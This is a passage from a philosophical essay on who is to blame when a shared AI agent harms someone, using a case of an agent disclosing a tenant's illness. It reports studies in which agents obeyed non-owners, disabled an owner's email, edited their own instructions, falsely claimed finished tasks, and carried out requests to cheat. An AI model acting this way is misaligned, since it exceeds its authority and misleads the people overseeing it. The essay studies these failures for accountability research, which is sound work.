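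The single-owner case is the most difficult for Llorca Albareda because the same letter goes out and is just as hard to foresee, but there is only one principal. Llorca Albareda could reply that many other people helped make the agent, including those who collected the data and those who decided what to reward in training. Llorca Albareda mentions large databases and training criteria as new objects of responsibility that distinguish AI from earlier technology.

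This reply is usually correct in practice. If the developer's own tests had shown that the model tended to reveal private information, the people involved could have predicted the letter by pooling what they knew, and the case would be one of many hands. But an agent could still surprise an owner who had collected all the data and trained it alone. So the reduction is a good guide to where to look for responsible people, but it does not show that the two problems are the same.

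The alternative is to treat the owner and the agent as a collective. Sven Nyholm proposes that people and the AI systems they supervise act together, so we should look to theories of responsibility for joint action. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, replies that people use such systems as instruments, even if the systems are agents of a kind. This seems to describe a single owner better, since the owner gives the agent a task and does not decide anything with it. Three partners may well form a group, but that does not make the agent a member of it.

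### Replacing responsibility gaps with control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and that we never have a reason to do the impossible. So fitting blame can always be assigned to someone, and there can be no gap.

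The argument works against their definition of a gap, but not against some others. Da Silva describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to assign and how much robust intuitions suggest we should, and these can conflict. The argument doesn't rule out Matthias's gap either, since he claims only that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

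Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people might see gaps where there are none. Some harms are accidents, for which blame is not fitting. In other cases, someone is to blame indirectly, as a drunk driver is to blame for getting into the car. People may also make the "anthropomorphic mistake" of assuming that an AI's act warrants as much blame as the same act by a human adult. If a human assistant had written to the tenant's employer, we would blame the assistant. But if the AI agent is not a moral agent, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say a young child is a better comparison, and we would not blame a young child.

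Their comparison cannot settle the matter by itself. If a child had written the letter, we would ask why an adult had given a child the tenant's medical information and let them write to strangers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks agree that this is the important question. They say an agent has a *control gap* when its control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. An agent with a control gap exposes others to an unacceptable risk, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

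The people who make, maintain and regulate an artificial agent have a duty to close its control gaps. They can give the agent a real capacity for moral judgment, or let humans understand and correct its decisions. They can also reduce the risk by adding technical safeguards or restricting where the agent operates. The partners' agent could send drafts for approval, strip health information from outgoing letters, or contact only the tenant. Restricting its contact to the tenant would have prevented the letter without improving the agent's moral judgment.

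When there are many principals, the duty itself may be unclear. The partners may think the operator will set the restrictions, while the operator assumes that landlords know what they can lawfully disclose. The agent will then have a control gap that either side could have closed. Some risk will remain even if everyone does their duty. If an agent with good safeguards still reveals an illness, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can call it a blameless accident, but the tenant may still think somebody owes them an explanation.

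### An abundance of answerable people

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that many people do owe such explanations. He uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. It would be callous of the driver to treat the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the family an answer, even if he can say only that he took every care and that the accident was beyond his control.

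On Kiener's view, a person is *strictly answerable* for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He draws on John Gardner's idea that a reason we have failed to satisfy becomes a reason to do the next best thing. If you should take your children to the beach today but cannot, you ought to take them tomorrow or at least apologize. Similarly, a driver who took every precaution but failed to prevent an accident can still acknowledge it and explain what happened.

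AI harms often have many contributors. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up on clear roads, and Dan fits the car with fuel-efficient tires that grip badly in the wet. The software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car crashes only because this error combines with the poor grip. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and the testers, regulators and interface designers may be too. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

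All three partners would be answerable for the letter, because they contributed to it and landlords have an obligation to guard their tenants' private information. Botto's voters are a less certain case. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI has an obligation to guard against the risks normally associated with it, but it is hard to say what that would require of someone who clicks on one picture.

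An abundance of responsible people creates a dilemma, because demanding answers from everyone is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary. The dilemma gets worse as the number of principals grows, since a painter cannot question thousands of voters. Kiener suggests that a suitable person could volunteer to take responsibility, and others could then fairly hold that person answerable. A DAO could appoint someone to this role before anything went wrong.

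A critic might object that answerability is not blame, so a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a gap exists only when responsibility is absent and we need it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and we do not call that a gap. When people reliably explain themselves to those they have harmed, he sees no clear need to blame them as well, unless their explanations reveal a fault.

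This reply works when the people questioned can give informative answers. But the tenant will most want to know why the letter mentioned the illness, and the partners can explain only why they used the agent and what they asked it to do. No person had a reason for disclosing the illness, because no person decided to disclose it. This problem can arise when the AI is an interpreter, but not when it is an executor, because the partners could then explain their votes.

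### No gap, or a welcome one

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) rejects the problem for another reason. As Llorca Albareda summarizes this position, responsibility is much richer and more dynamic than the idea of a gap suggests. We hold people responsible in many ways, including by criticizing them, asking for explanations and demanding that they change. If blame does not fit, another response may, such as an apology from the partners or the operator's restricting the agent. We can therefore still respond to a harm, but someone who thinks that blame in particular is owed to the tenant will not accept a substitute.

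John Danaher accepts that gaps exist and thinks we should sometimes welcome them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers choices in which every option sacrifices something important. Suppose the partners have one cheap flat and two families who urgently need it. Whoever chooses will wrong or disappoint someone and may feel guilty for years. People often delegate such choices to others, who then bear the burden. Danaher argues that a machine can take over the choice with less harm, as long as we accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

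His argument applies only when the options are about equally defensible. The letter was not a tragic choice, because the partners could have offered the tenant a payment plan. Groups could also misuse the argument by calling a decision impossibly hard when they only want to avoid blame. And people still have to tell the machine which families to consider and what counts as need, so they would have to answer for those criteria.

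### Refusing, asking and warning

Before sending the letter, the agent could have refused to write to the employer, asked the partners what to do, or warned them and gone ahead. Each option would have changed what the partners knew or could still prevent, and so what we could blame them for.

If the agent refuses, nobody has a disclosure to answer for, but the partners' conduct up to that point is no better. If A had told the agent to embarrass the tenant, A would be just as malicious despite the refusal, though to blame for less. And if the partners then used another agent to get around the refusal, they could no longer say they had not realized there was a problem.

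A refusal can also cause harm. If the agent declines to order an urgent boiler repair because the partners disagree about the cost, the tenant may be poisoned. An agent that refuses should therefore tell its principals promptly, so that they can act themselves. Otherwise, the partners may reasonably believe that the repair is under way.

If the agent sends a draft and waits for approval, it returns the judgment to the principals, and whoever approves the draft has made the decision that no principal made in the original case. It matters whom the agent asks, because if it asks only B, who doesn't know the illness is a secret, B may approve the letter in good faith while C, who would have stopped it, never sees it.

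The effect of a warning depends on how specific it is. Sparrow thinks that if manufacturers disclose that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility. Matthias adds that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a product without advertising its dangers. But the partners would learn almost nothing about this letter from a line in the terms of service saying that the agent can make mistakes. If the agent wrote, "I will tell the employer about the illness tomorrow unless you object," they would know what it planned to disclose, to whom and when, and how to stop it.

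Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness shows how much difference this makes. Suppose B originally saw a 1 percent chance that the agent would disclose something private, and could have removed that risk by telling the agent to write only to the tenant. Ignoring the small effort this would have taken, B's score for not giving that instruction is 0.01. Now suppose the agent sends the specific warning to all three partners, and B thinks each of the others has an independent 50 percent chance of objecting. If B does nothing, there is a one in four chance that the letter will go out, so B's score rises to 0.25. If B knows that nobody else received the warning, the score rises to 1.

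A warning can therefore add to the principals' blame, but it need not reduce anyone else's. It is a poor excuse for a developer or operator who could easily have made the agent wait for approval, unless they had good reason to let it proceed, for example because a delay would have been dangerous.

Principals may also count on the AI to refuse harmful instructions. By the same formula, if A gives a careless order but is 95 percent sure that the agent would refuse to do anything harmful, A's score is at most 0.05. Such a low score is reasonable only if A had good grounds for the belief. A has some grounds if the agent has refused similar orders in careful tests and can see the tenant's file, but not if A knows only that it once refused to write an insulting letter.

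Relying on an AI also differs from relying on a colleague. If the partners had asked B to check every letter and B had neglected to, we could blame B. But the agent may not be the kind of thing we can blame if it fails to refuse. The operator may be at fault for promising a check that did not work, but if nobody promised one, the partners had no check.

People may come to rely on the agent without deciding to. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that AI can extend its users' moral agency, but can also undermine their autonomy and so reduce their responsibility. After a year of sensible refusals by the agent, the partners might stop thinking about whether their instructions could hurt anyone. The agent may then have partly caused their carelessness, though they could have noticed the habit forming.

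The risk is greatest when the partners and the agent rely on each other to catch harmful instructions. Suppose the developer trained the agent to treat an instruction from several authorized people as a sign that somebody has already considered the harm. Each partner sends instructions freely, expecting the agent to refuse anything wrong, and the agent complies because three partners have agreed, so nobody checks the letter.

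## Can responsibility be traced to those who set up or joined the arrangement?

If nobody checks the letter, nobody is in control of it when the agent sends it. But the partners decided to use the agent, an operator set it up, and a developer built it. They all had time to think, so we may be able to blame them for those earlier choices.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, explain tracing with the example of a drunk driver. Dan gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are too slow. By then he can't help it, which would normally excuse him. We blame him anyway, because he was in control when he decided to drink. According to the *tracing principle*, a person can be responsible for a harm they couldn't control when it happened if it resulted from their earlier free choice and they could reasonably have foreseen such a result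 when they made that choice. The principle does not apply to a driver impaired by an unknown side effect of a new medicine, an example from Shabo's *More Trouble with Tracing* (2014).

### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argues that the requirement of foresight is often not met in cases where we still want to blame someone. In one of his examples, 15-year-old Jeff notices that the boys who get attention from girls are jerks, and trains himself to be like them. By middle age he is rude without thinking about it, and as a manager he lays off a group of long-serving employees in a despicable way. Jeff seems blameworthy, even if he can no longer help being a jerk, yet no 15-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise the requirement of foresight, or accept that people are responsible less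 often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how we describe it. He could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and they think that is enough, even though he could not have foreseen that he would fire those people on that day, or that he would fire anyone. Someone who chooses to get drunk doesn't have to foresee exactly what they will do to be responsible for it either.

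The same dispute arises over AI. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines to AI agents, which may make errors or follow instructions that a third party has planted in something they read. Fischer and Tognazzini's reply seems to work here too. Nobody could have foreseen that the partners' agent would tell this employer about this illness, but anyone who gives an agent both a tenant's file and an email account can foresee that it might send private information to the wrong person.

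The reply needs a limit, because every harm is foreseeable if we describe it broadly enough. A reasonable limit is that the description must be specific enough to suggest a precaution. Everyone knows that an AI agent might do something bad, but the only precaution this suggests is not using the agent. The risk that it will reveal private information is specific enough, because people can respond by keeping medical details out of its reach.

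Shabo thinks the reply may succeed in Jeff's case because Jeff decided to become a certain kind of person. Other people develop a serious fault gradually, without any moment when they should have noticed the danger. Shabo suggests that they might be responsible for the cumulative effect of what they freely did, even if they could not have foreseen it at any particular time.

Shabo is writing about character, but a shared agent can change in a similar way. Suppose A gives it an email account in January, B adds the tenants' files in March, and in June C tells it to handle routine matters without asking. Nobody decided to create an agent that could reveal a tenant's illness unsupervised. The partners are harder to hold responsible than a person who developed a fault alone, because each partner may have known about only one of the changes. If they had agreed to review the agent's permissions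 every few months, they would have had a chance to notice the danger.

Some philosophers would abandon tracing. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) discusses Matt King's view that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. Agule, in *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song*, objects that tracing exposes people to blame for bad luck. Odysseus had himself tied to a mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. Agule thinks that if his helplessness had led to some later wrong, he would have been unlucky but not blameworthy. An operator who hands a decision to an AI agent after careful testing is in much the same position.

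Agule's objection is less serious if we trace blame only to choices that were careless or malicious when people made them. Then, whether or not we accept tracing, we have to ask how much care the people who set up the partners' agent took. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether they are to blame for the letter or only for their carelessness.

### Four earlier choices

Dan made the earlier choice and also did the later harm, whereas in the case of the letter, people made the earlier choices and an AI agent wrote to the employer. This difference may not matter much. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that someone who encouraged a driver to drink might share liability for the accident. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person who causes someone else's free action by intentionally creating the conditions for it can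 be fully blameworthy for that action, though others may be to blame too. If so, a person who deliberately sets up an AI agent to do harm cannot escape blame because the agent took the final step. Most people who set up shared agents don't intend any harm, so the usual charge against them will be carelessness.

The developer makes the first of these choices by building the system. It can foresee that customers will connect its model to private records, even though it cannot foresee this tenant, and it can test whether the model leaks those records. It can also foresee trouble from selling the model for shared use if the model cannot keep users' roles apart. A developer that found such a fault and told nobody would be to blame even if the operator was careless too.

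Whoever chooses the aggregation rule can less easily plead ignorance. The rule allowed an eviction that every partner opposed, and anyone could have foreseen this by listing the possible answers in advance. We can reasonably expect an operator who supplies the same form to hundreds of landlords to do this, but it would be harsh to expect it of three partners who have never heard of the discursive dilemma. Someone who picks a rule because it will let everybody deny responsibility is acting in bad faith.

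Connecting an agent to powerful tools is often the choice with the most foreseeable risks. The agent could not have sent its letter without access to both the tenant's file and an email account. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that disabled its owner's email setup at someone else's request. They ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not configured access controls, the framework developers who let it run any command on its computer, or the company that trained the model. The owner, the framework developers and the company had all made their choices before the request, and they could have limited the damage without predicting who would ask for what.

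Joining as a principal is usually the weakest basis for blame. A new member knows that the agent will combine their messages with other people's, but may know little about how, depending largely on what the operator told them. A person who clicks on one of Botto's pictures has barely joined an arrangement, whereas C entered a business partnership and agreed to its voting rule. Members make a further choice when they stay. If the agent has already leaked one tenant's details and C carries on as before, C can no longer say that the next leak was unforeseeable. But staying is not always wrong, since a member who leaves may lose the chance to get the agent fixed.

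### Being responsible for a responsibility gap

The strategy test often leaves nobody responsible, because few people can prevent an outcome regardless of what the others do. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, therefore ask whether anyone could have prevented this gap in responsibility. A person is *second-order responsible* for a harm if nobody is responsible for it in the ordinary way, but that person could have guaranteed that either the harm would not happen or somebody would be responsible for it.

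In their simplest example, two factories on a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. The first factory decides whether to dump its pollutant, and the second decides after seeing what the first has done.

| First factory | Second factory | Do the fish die? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | No | – |
| Holds back | Dumps | Yes | The second factory |
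| Dumps | Holds back | Yes | Nobody, but the first factory is second-order responsible |
| Dumps | Dumps | Yes | Nobody, but the first factory is second-order responsible |

If the first factory dumps its waste, neither factory could have guaranteed the fish's survival. The first could not because the second might have dumped its waste anyway, and by the time the second chose, it was too late. But if the first factory had not dumped its waste, the second could have saved the fish, and so would have been responsible if they died.

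Jiang and Naumov also give an everyday example. If a reviewer for a conference fails to review a paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the conference chair is second-order responsible. If the chair is ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, nobody is second-order responsible either, and we can ask who is third-order responsible for that gap.

Jiang and Naumov prove that these questions eventually end. If *n* people each act once, in a fixed order, and some combination of their actions would have avoided the harm, then somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than *n*. If the last person to act could still have prevented the harm, they are responsible and there is no gap. So whenever there is a gap, the last person's choice made no difference, and we can leave them out and ask who among the others could have avoided the gap. Each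 round removes one more person, so we must find someone responsible after at most *n* rounds.

The definition can also apply to the people who choose a voting rule. Suppose the operator has to give the partners some rule, and chooses the vote on three questions over a rule that lets any partner veto a filing. By the strategy test, nobody is responsible for an eviction under the vote, but all three partners would be responsible for one under the veto. The operator is therefore second-order responsible for the eviction.

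This does not show that the operator is to blame. Like the strategy test, the definition leaves out what people knew and how much care they took, and it shares some of that test's odd results. If the first factory dumps its waste and the second holds back, the first has killed the fish by itself, so calling it responsible only for a gap seems too mild. The avoidance test would hold it responsible for killing the fish. Higher-order responsibility is more useful to someone designing a procedure, because it identifies who could have ensured that there would be somebody to hold responsible.

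### Taking care of a group's rules

Miller (2021) argues in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* that when a group does harm and no individual seems to be to blame, we have usually expected too little of its members. People who act through a group can do more damage, so they owe others more care. A driver can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a car part will fail, but a manufacturer that buys a million of those parts cannot. Similarly, a landlord may never see an error that affects one filing in a thousand, but an operator that handles ten thousand filings should expect about ten.

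Miller adds that members with the knowledge and authority to redesign the group's rules have *caretaker responsibility*, a duty to do what we can reasonably expect of someone in their position to make the group sensitive to moral concerns. Parents have a similar duty toward young children, who cannot yet take proper care themselves.

In Miller's main example, three engineers at a car company review a cheap ignition switch. One thinks it is unsafe, another has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Under the company's policy, they take a vote and the senior engineer writes a single report. The board defers to it, and six drivers die. Miller blames the senior engineer for not reconsidering when colleagues had doubts. The people who set up the review are also to blame, since it used only three engineers, allowed no dissenting opinions and offered no appeal. But if the engineer who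 objected had kept protesting until the company demoted her, she would not be to blame. Miller thinks theories that spread a group's blame over all its members are unfair to people like her.

The partners' form has some of the same faults. It leaves no room for comments and gives nobody a chance to object to the result. The operator could have changed the form, and the partners could have asked for the change. Miller also thinks that people who produce AI agents have caretaker duties when they design them and decide whether to release them, and that these duties at least partly close the AI responsibility gap. They may not close it completely, since a caretaker who took all reasonable care is not to blame if bad luck leads to harm. Some groups also have no obvious caretaker. If a DAO can change its rules only by a vote, a member who wants to fix them may be as powerless as one who wants to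 stop a harmful proposal.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, gives everyone a share of responsibility, mainly for what happens next. Buddeberg draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that we are all jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them, and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. The other main source is Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops. Young thought that if we look only for someone to hold liable, people can excuse themselves by pleading ignorance or powerlessness. She argued instead that everyone whose actions help sustain an injustice should work with others to end it, and that those with more power should do more. Buddeberg finds similar exploitation of the workers who label data for AI systems.

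On this view, a Botto voter does not have to feel guilty about a copied painting but should support a proposal to check for copies, and the DAO's largest token holders should do more. Because the duty is so general, it is hard to say when someone has failed to meet it. It also can't be used to identify who wronged the tenant, but it doesn't have to be, because Buddeberg offers it as an addition to individual liability.

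### Finding out who did what

To trace the letter to particular people, an investigator would need to know who sent each instruction and what it said, which rules and permissions were in force, and why the agent acted as it did. Current systems may not provide this information reliably.

Shapira and colleagues gave six AI agents email accounts, a chat service and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents repeatedly obeyed people who were not their owners, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently or most recently. Each agent's instructions named its owner, but the agents had no reliable way to verify who was writing to them. The study shows that an investigator cannot assume that an instruction came from the person whose name appears beside it. The agents did resist some attempts,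 and because the researchers were looking for failures, the study does not show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that accountability depends on verifiable identity and reliable authentication, which today's agents lack. They also describe proposals to log what agents do and to give each one an identifier that leads back to a human principal. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an AI agent initiative whose priorities include identity and authorization.

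It can be just as hard to establish which rules were in force. The agents in this study could edit their own operating instructions and memory files, so the version an investigator finds may differ from the one the agent was following. An operator can prevent this by keeping dated copies that the agent cannot change.

An agent's own explanation is not enough evidence of its reasons. In several cases, the agents in the study reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Investigators should compare an agent's reports with independent records. They can also rerun the agent without one of the instructions, doing so several times because its responses vary. If the partners' agent usually leaves the employer alone when investigators omit B's refusal to pay for lawyers, the refusal probably mattered.

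The logs of AI agents working as a team can be very long, so researchers have tried to automate the search for what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method identified the agent that caused the failure 53.5 percent of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2 percent of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reported a method that beat earlier ones at finding the step in the same logs. Still, all the methods it compared were much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

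The low scores may partly reflect how researchers measured success. Zhang and colleagues' test accepts only one step as the cause of each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts given the complete logs of 289 runs disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60 percent of cases. Experts who expected the agents to search the web first, for example, saw a different mistake from those who thought the agents could start by writing code. When In and colleagues asked language models the same question several times and accepted more than one answer, the models' answers matched the experts' views well.

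Another way to test these methods is to create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. *DeFA* (2026) notes that even then, some of the failures have more than one acceptable explanation.

### Why a complete log does not settle who is to blame

Suppose the partners had a perfect log of how the agent wrote the letter, including every message, every file it opened and every draft. One investigator might think the agent's mistake was to contact the employer at all. Another might think it could ask for an advance on the tenant's wages without mentioning the illness. A third might say it should have asked the partners first. They agree about what happened but disagree about what the agent should have done, so a more detailed log would not settle their disagreement.

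Finding the agent's mistake also doesn't establish which people are to blame for it. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) counts the duties of a person's role as a kind of responsibility separate from cause, liability and blame. A log is good evidence of causes, but to decide whether B neglected a duty, we also need to know what the partners had agreed that B would do. To decide how much to blame B, we need to know what B knew or should have known about the illness.

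Many of the important choices also come before the log begins, such as a developer's decision to skip a test or an operator's decision not to require approval. Failures to act are easy to miss, too. If C saw a draft of the letter on a colleague's screen and did nothing, the log would not show that.

### What secret ballots and privacy cost

A group may have good reasons not to keep a record of who said what. Secret ballots protect people from pressure and retaliation, and make it harder to buy votes because the buyer cannot check how people voted. But without a record, a victim such as the tenant may never learn who voted for what.

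A small group that votes by secret ballot may lose the record of who voted for what without gaining much secrecy. A unanimous result shows how everyone voted, and after a 2–1 vote, the person who lost knows how the other two voted. In a large crowd, secrecy protects people better and usually hides less that matters, because one ballot rarely explains much of the result. The group need not hide who chose the voting rule or who gave the agent its tools, so we can still hold those people responsible for those decisions. An operator could also seal the individual ballots and open them only after a serious harm, but people who know that this might happen may vote less freely.

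A complete log also creates a privacy risk. It would include the partners' messages about the tenant's illness, and anyone with access to it could reveal the secret again. C might also hesitate to write a frank warning if a lawyer could read it later. The operator could keep a permanent record of who sent each message and when, but delete the contents after a few months. If the tenant complained after that, C might be unable to prove having asked the agent to keep the illness private.

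## How do people act and assign blame when a decision is shared?

If the partners knew that nobody could find out whose message led to the letter, they might take less care over what they wrote. The tenant would still want somebody to blame. Economists and psychologists have studied how people behave in both positions, but mostly in groups without an AI or with one person instructing an AI.

### Acting when someone else might do it anyway

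Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the gassing of healthy young mice. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Everyone who agreed got €10, and if even one person agreed, all eight mice died. (The mice were laboratory surplus that would otherwise all have died, as participants learned afterward.)

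Of the people deciding alone, 46.0 percent agreed to have a mouse killed. In groups of eight, 58.6 percent agreed, and no mouse survived in any of the 16 groups. Nearly all the mice would have died even if people in groups had agreed only as often as people deciding alone, because the mice were spared only if all eight members refused. The chance of that would have been 0.54⁸, which is less than 1 percent.

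But sharing the decision also changed what people did. Participants in groups estimated the chance that the other seven would all refuse, which is the chance that their own choice would be pivotal. The lower their estimate, the more likely they were to take the money, though about 18 percent of those who were certain they could not save the mice turned it down. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give people who took the money a low blameworthiness score if they thought their choice was unlikely to be pivotal.

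Falk and colleagues got a similar result when the choice was between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3 percent did. When the groups learned that their donation was lost and chose again, the figure rose to 70.8 percent, while repetition made almost no difference to people deciding alone. Participants in groups had greatly overestimated their influence, and they became less generous once experience corrected this.

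In a third version, another 240 people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. About 32 percent took the money while the donation was still safe, and about 95 percent did once somebody had destroyed it. This complicates the idea of letting colleagues see each other's requests to a shared agent. Seeing the requests helps if colleagues can still object, but if one request is enough to make the agent act, they may only learn that holding back is pointless. Falk and colleagues did not test a rule that let anyone veto the harm. Under such a rule, one refusal would have saved all eight mice, so nobody could have used the excuse that refusing was useless.

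People may also share decisions to protect themselves. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, ran two experiments on how losses and regret affected people's choice between deciding alone and joining a group. As their title suggests, they think groups partly protect their members from both regret and responsibility. A manager who asks five colleagues to help instruct an agent may want their knowledge, or may want to share the blame if things go wrong.

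### Asking a machine to cheat

An AI can shield people from responsibility in a different way, because they can tell it what to achieve without saying how. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people privately observe ten die rolls and report the results. They earn one cent for reporting a one and six cents for reporting a six, and nobody checks. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

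| Who reports, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reports each roll | About 95% |
| A machine follows rules that state what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learns from one of three sets of example reports, which the participant picks | About 50% |
| A machine follows a dial that runs from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

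Someone who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two. Someone using the dial only has to turn it toward profit. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to see themselves as having asked for it.

People who picked dishonest examples could not easily claim that they didn't know what would happen. When the researchers showed the example sets to a separate group, most people correctly predicted what a machine trained on each would do. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were honest at about the same rates as participants in the first study.

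Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, and experiments with such instructions found smaller effects. About a quarter of 390 participants asked for some cheating, and they did not clearly ask for more from a machine than from a human assistant. In a similar experiment on tax, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human to declare 85.0 percent. Human and machine assistants differed much more in how often they complied. Humans carried out about 25 to 40 percent of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 percent of such requests in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more or less often.

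The sums were tiny, and each agent had only one principal. Suppose an operator gave each of the three partners a dial running from "be patient" to "recover the money" and had the agent follow the median of their settings. Each partner could ask for toughness without mentioning threats, and could think that their own setting would probably change nothing. These two excuses might reinforce each other, or the partners might behave better because they would be embarrassed in front of each other.

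### Whom people blame in a committee

Shapley and Shubik's measure of voting power credits the member whose vote completes the majority with passing the bill. *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014) tested whether that member also gets the blame. The experiment put 144 students into groups of six. In each group, three members voted publicly, one after another, on whether to give everyone 5 points or to give each voter 9 and each of the other three only 1. One of the three without a vote could then give up a point to take up to 7 points in total from the voters.

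When the unequal split won, the person whose vote completed the majority lost 2.12 points on average. The other supporter who voted while the result was still open lost 1.72. A third supporter, who voted after the result was settled, lost 0.86, and people who voted for the equal split lost almost nothing.

Bartling and colleagues use "pivotal" only for the voter who completes the majority, whereas Chockler and Halpern's definition covers both members of a 2–1 majority. The table compares the punishments with the formal measures. U is a vote for the unequal split, E is a vote for the equal one, and the figures are listed in voting order.

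| Votes | Points lost | Degree of responsibility | Responsible on the strategy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, U, U | 1.50, 1.85, 0.86 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | Nobody |
| U, U, E | 1.86, 1.92, 0.26 | 1, 1, 0 | Nobody |
| U, E, U | 1.68, 0.07, 2.39 | 1, 0, 1 | Third voter |
| E, U, U | 0.11, 1.83, 2.33 | 0, 1, 1 | Second and third voters |

Neither measure predicts the punishments well. Chockler and Halpern's measure treats the two supporters in a 2–1 vote the same, but participants punished the voter who completed the majority significantly more when that person voted last. Under the strategy test, no one is responsible when the first two voters choose the unequal split, because neither could have been sure of preventing it, but participants still punished them. Participants seem to have cared about what a person voted for, whether the vote could still affect the result, and whether it settled the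 result.

Some voters acted as though they expected this. Of 43 people who always chose the unequal split when they voted last and their vote decided the outcome, 9 voted for the equal split when they were second and the first voter had chosen the unequal one. This left the decision to the third voter, and on average they gained from it, because avoiding punishment outweighed the risk of losing the vote.

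People may not always assign extra blame to the voter who completes a majority. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the experiment with 270 people and several changes: participants played six rounds, one of the two splits was preselected, and some groups chose their voters by school grades. The first person to vote for the unequal split lost the most, 2.30 points on average, while the completing voter lost 1.82. It is hard to know why the order reversed, because so much changed at once and Kraus had not registered the hypotheses in advance. Kraus also found little sign that choosing the preselected option protected voters from punishment after accounting for other motives. If that holds more widely, the partners could expect little sympathy for saying that their agent would have filed unless someone objected.

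Gerstenberg and Lagnado's work suggests one reason such details matter. They distinguish how close a contribution came to being pivotal from how *critical* it seemed beforehand, meaning how much the group appeared to depend on it. The first person to vote may seem critical because they can set the direction for everyone else, even if someone else later casts the deciding vote.

People also pay attention to who made the proposal. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, by Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, 96 people played a game in which five members with different numbers of votes divided money between themselves and the other players. One randomly chosen member proposed a division, which needed 51 of the 100 votes to pass. The other players could then deduct points from each member at no cost to themselves. When the division was unfair, they mainly punished the proposer,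 and then the member with the most votes. Otherwise they paid little attention to how many votes each member held.

That is often reasonable. In one version the members held 48, 19, 14, 11 and 8 votes. Shapley and Shubik's measure gives the largest member 3/5 of the power and each of the others 1/10, because adding 8 votes to the largest member's 48 makes a majority just as adding 19 does. But the participants never learned how anyone had voted. The four smaller members could have passed the proposal with their combined 52 votes, so participants who punished the largest member might have been punishing someone who had voted against it.

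The proposer also had unusual leverage, since nobody got any money if three proposals failed. To see whether this explained the blame, Duch and colleagues ran a smaller experiment, with 24 people, in which rejecting an unfair proposal sometimes led to an equal split. Participants still punished the proposer most. In an organization that votes on what its AI agent should do, the person who drafts the instruction might likewise take most of the blame, even if their vote counted for little.

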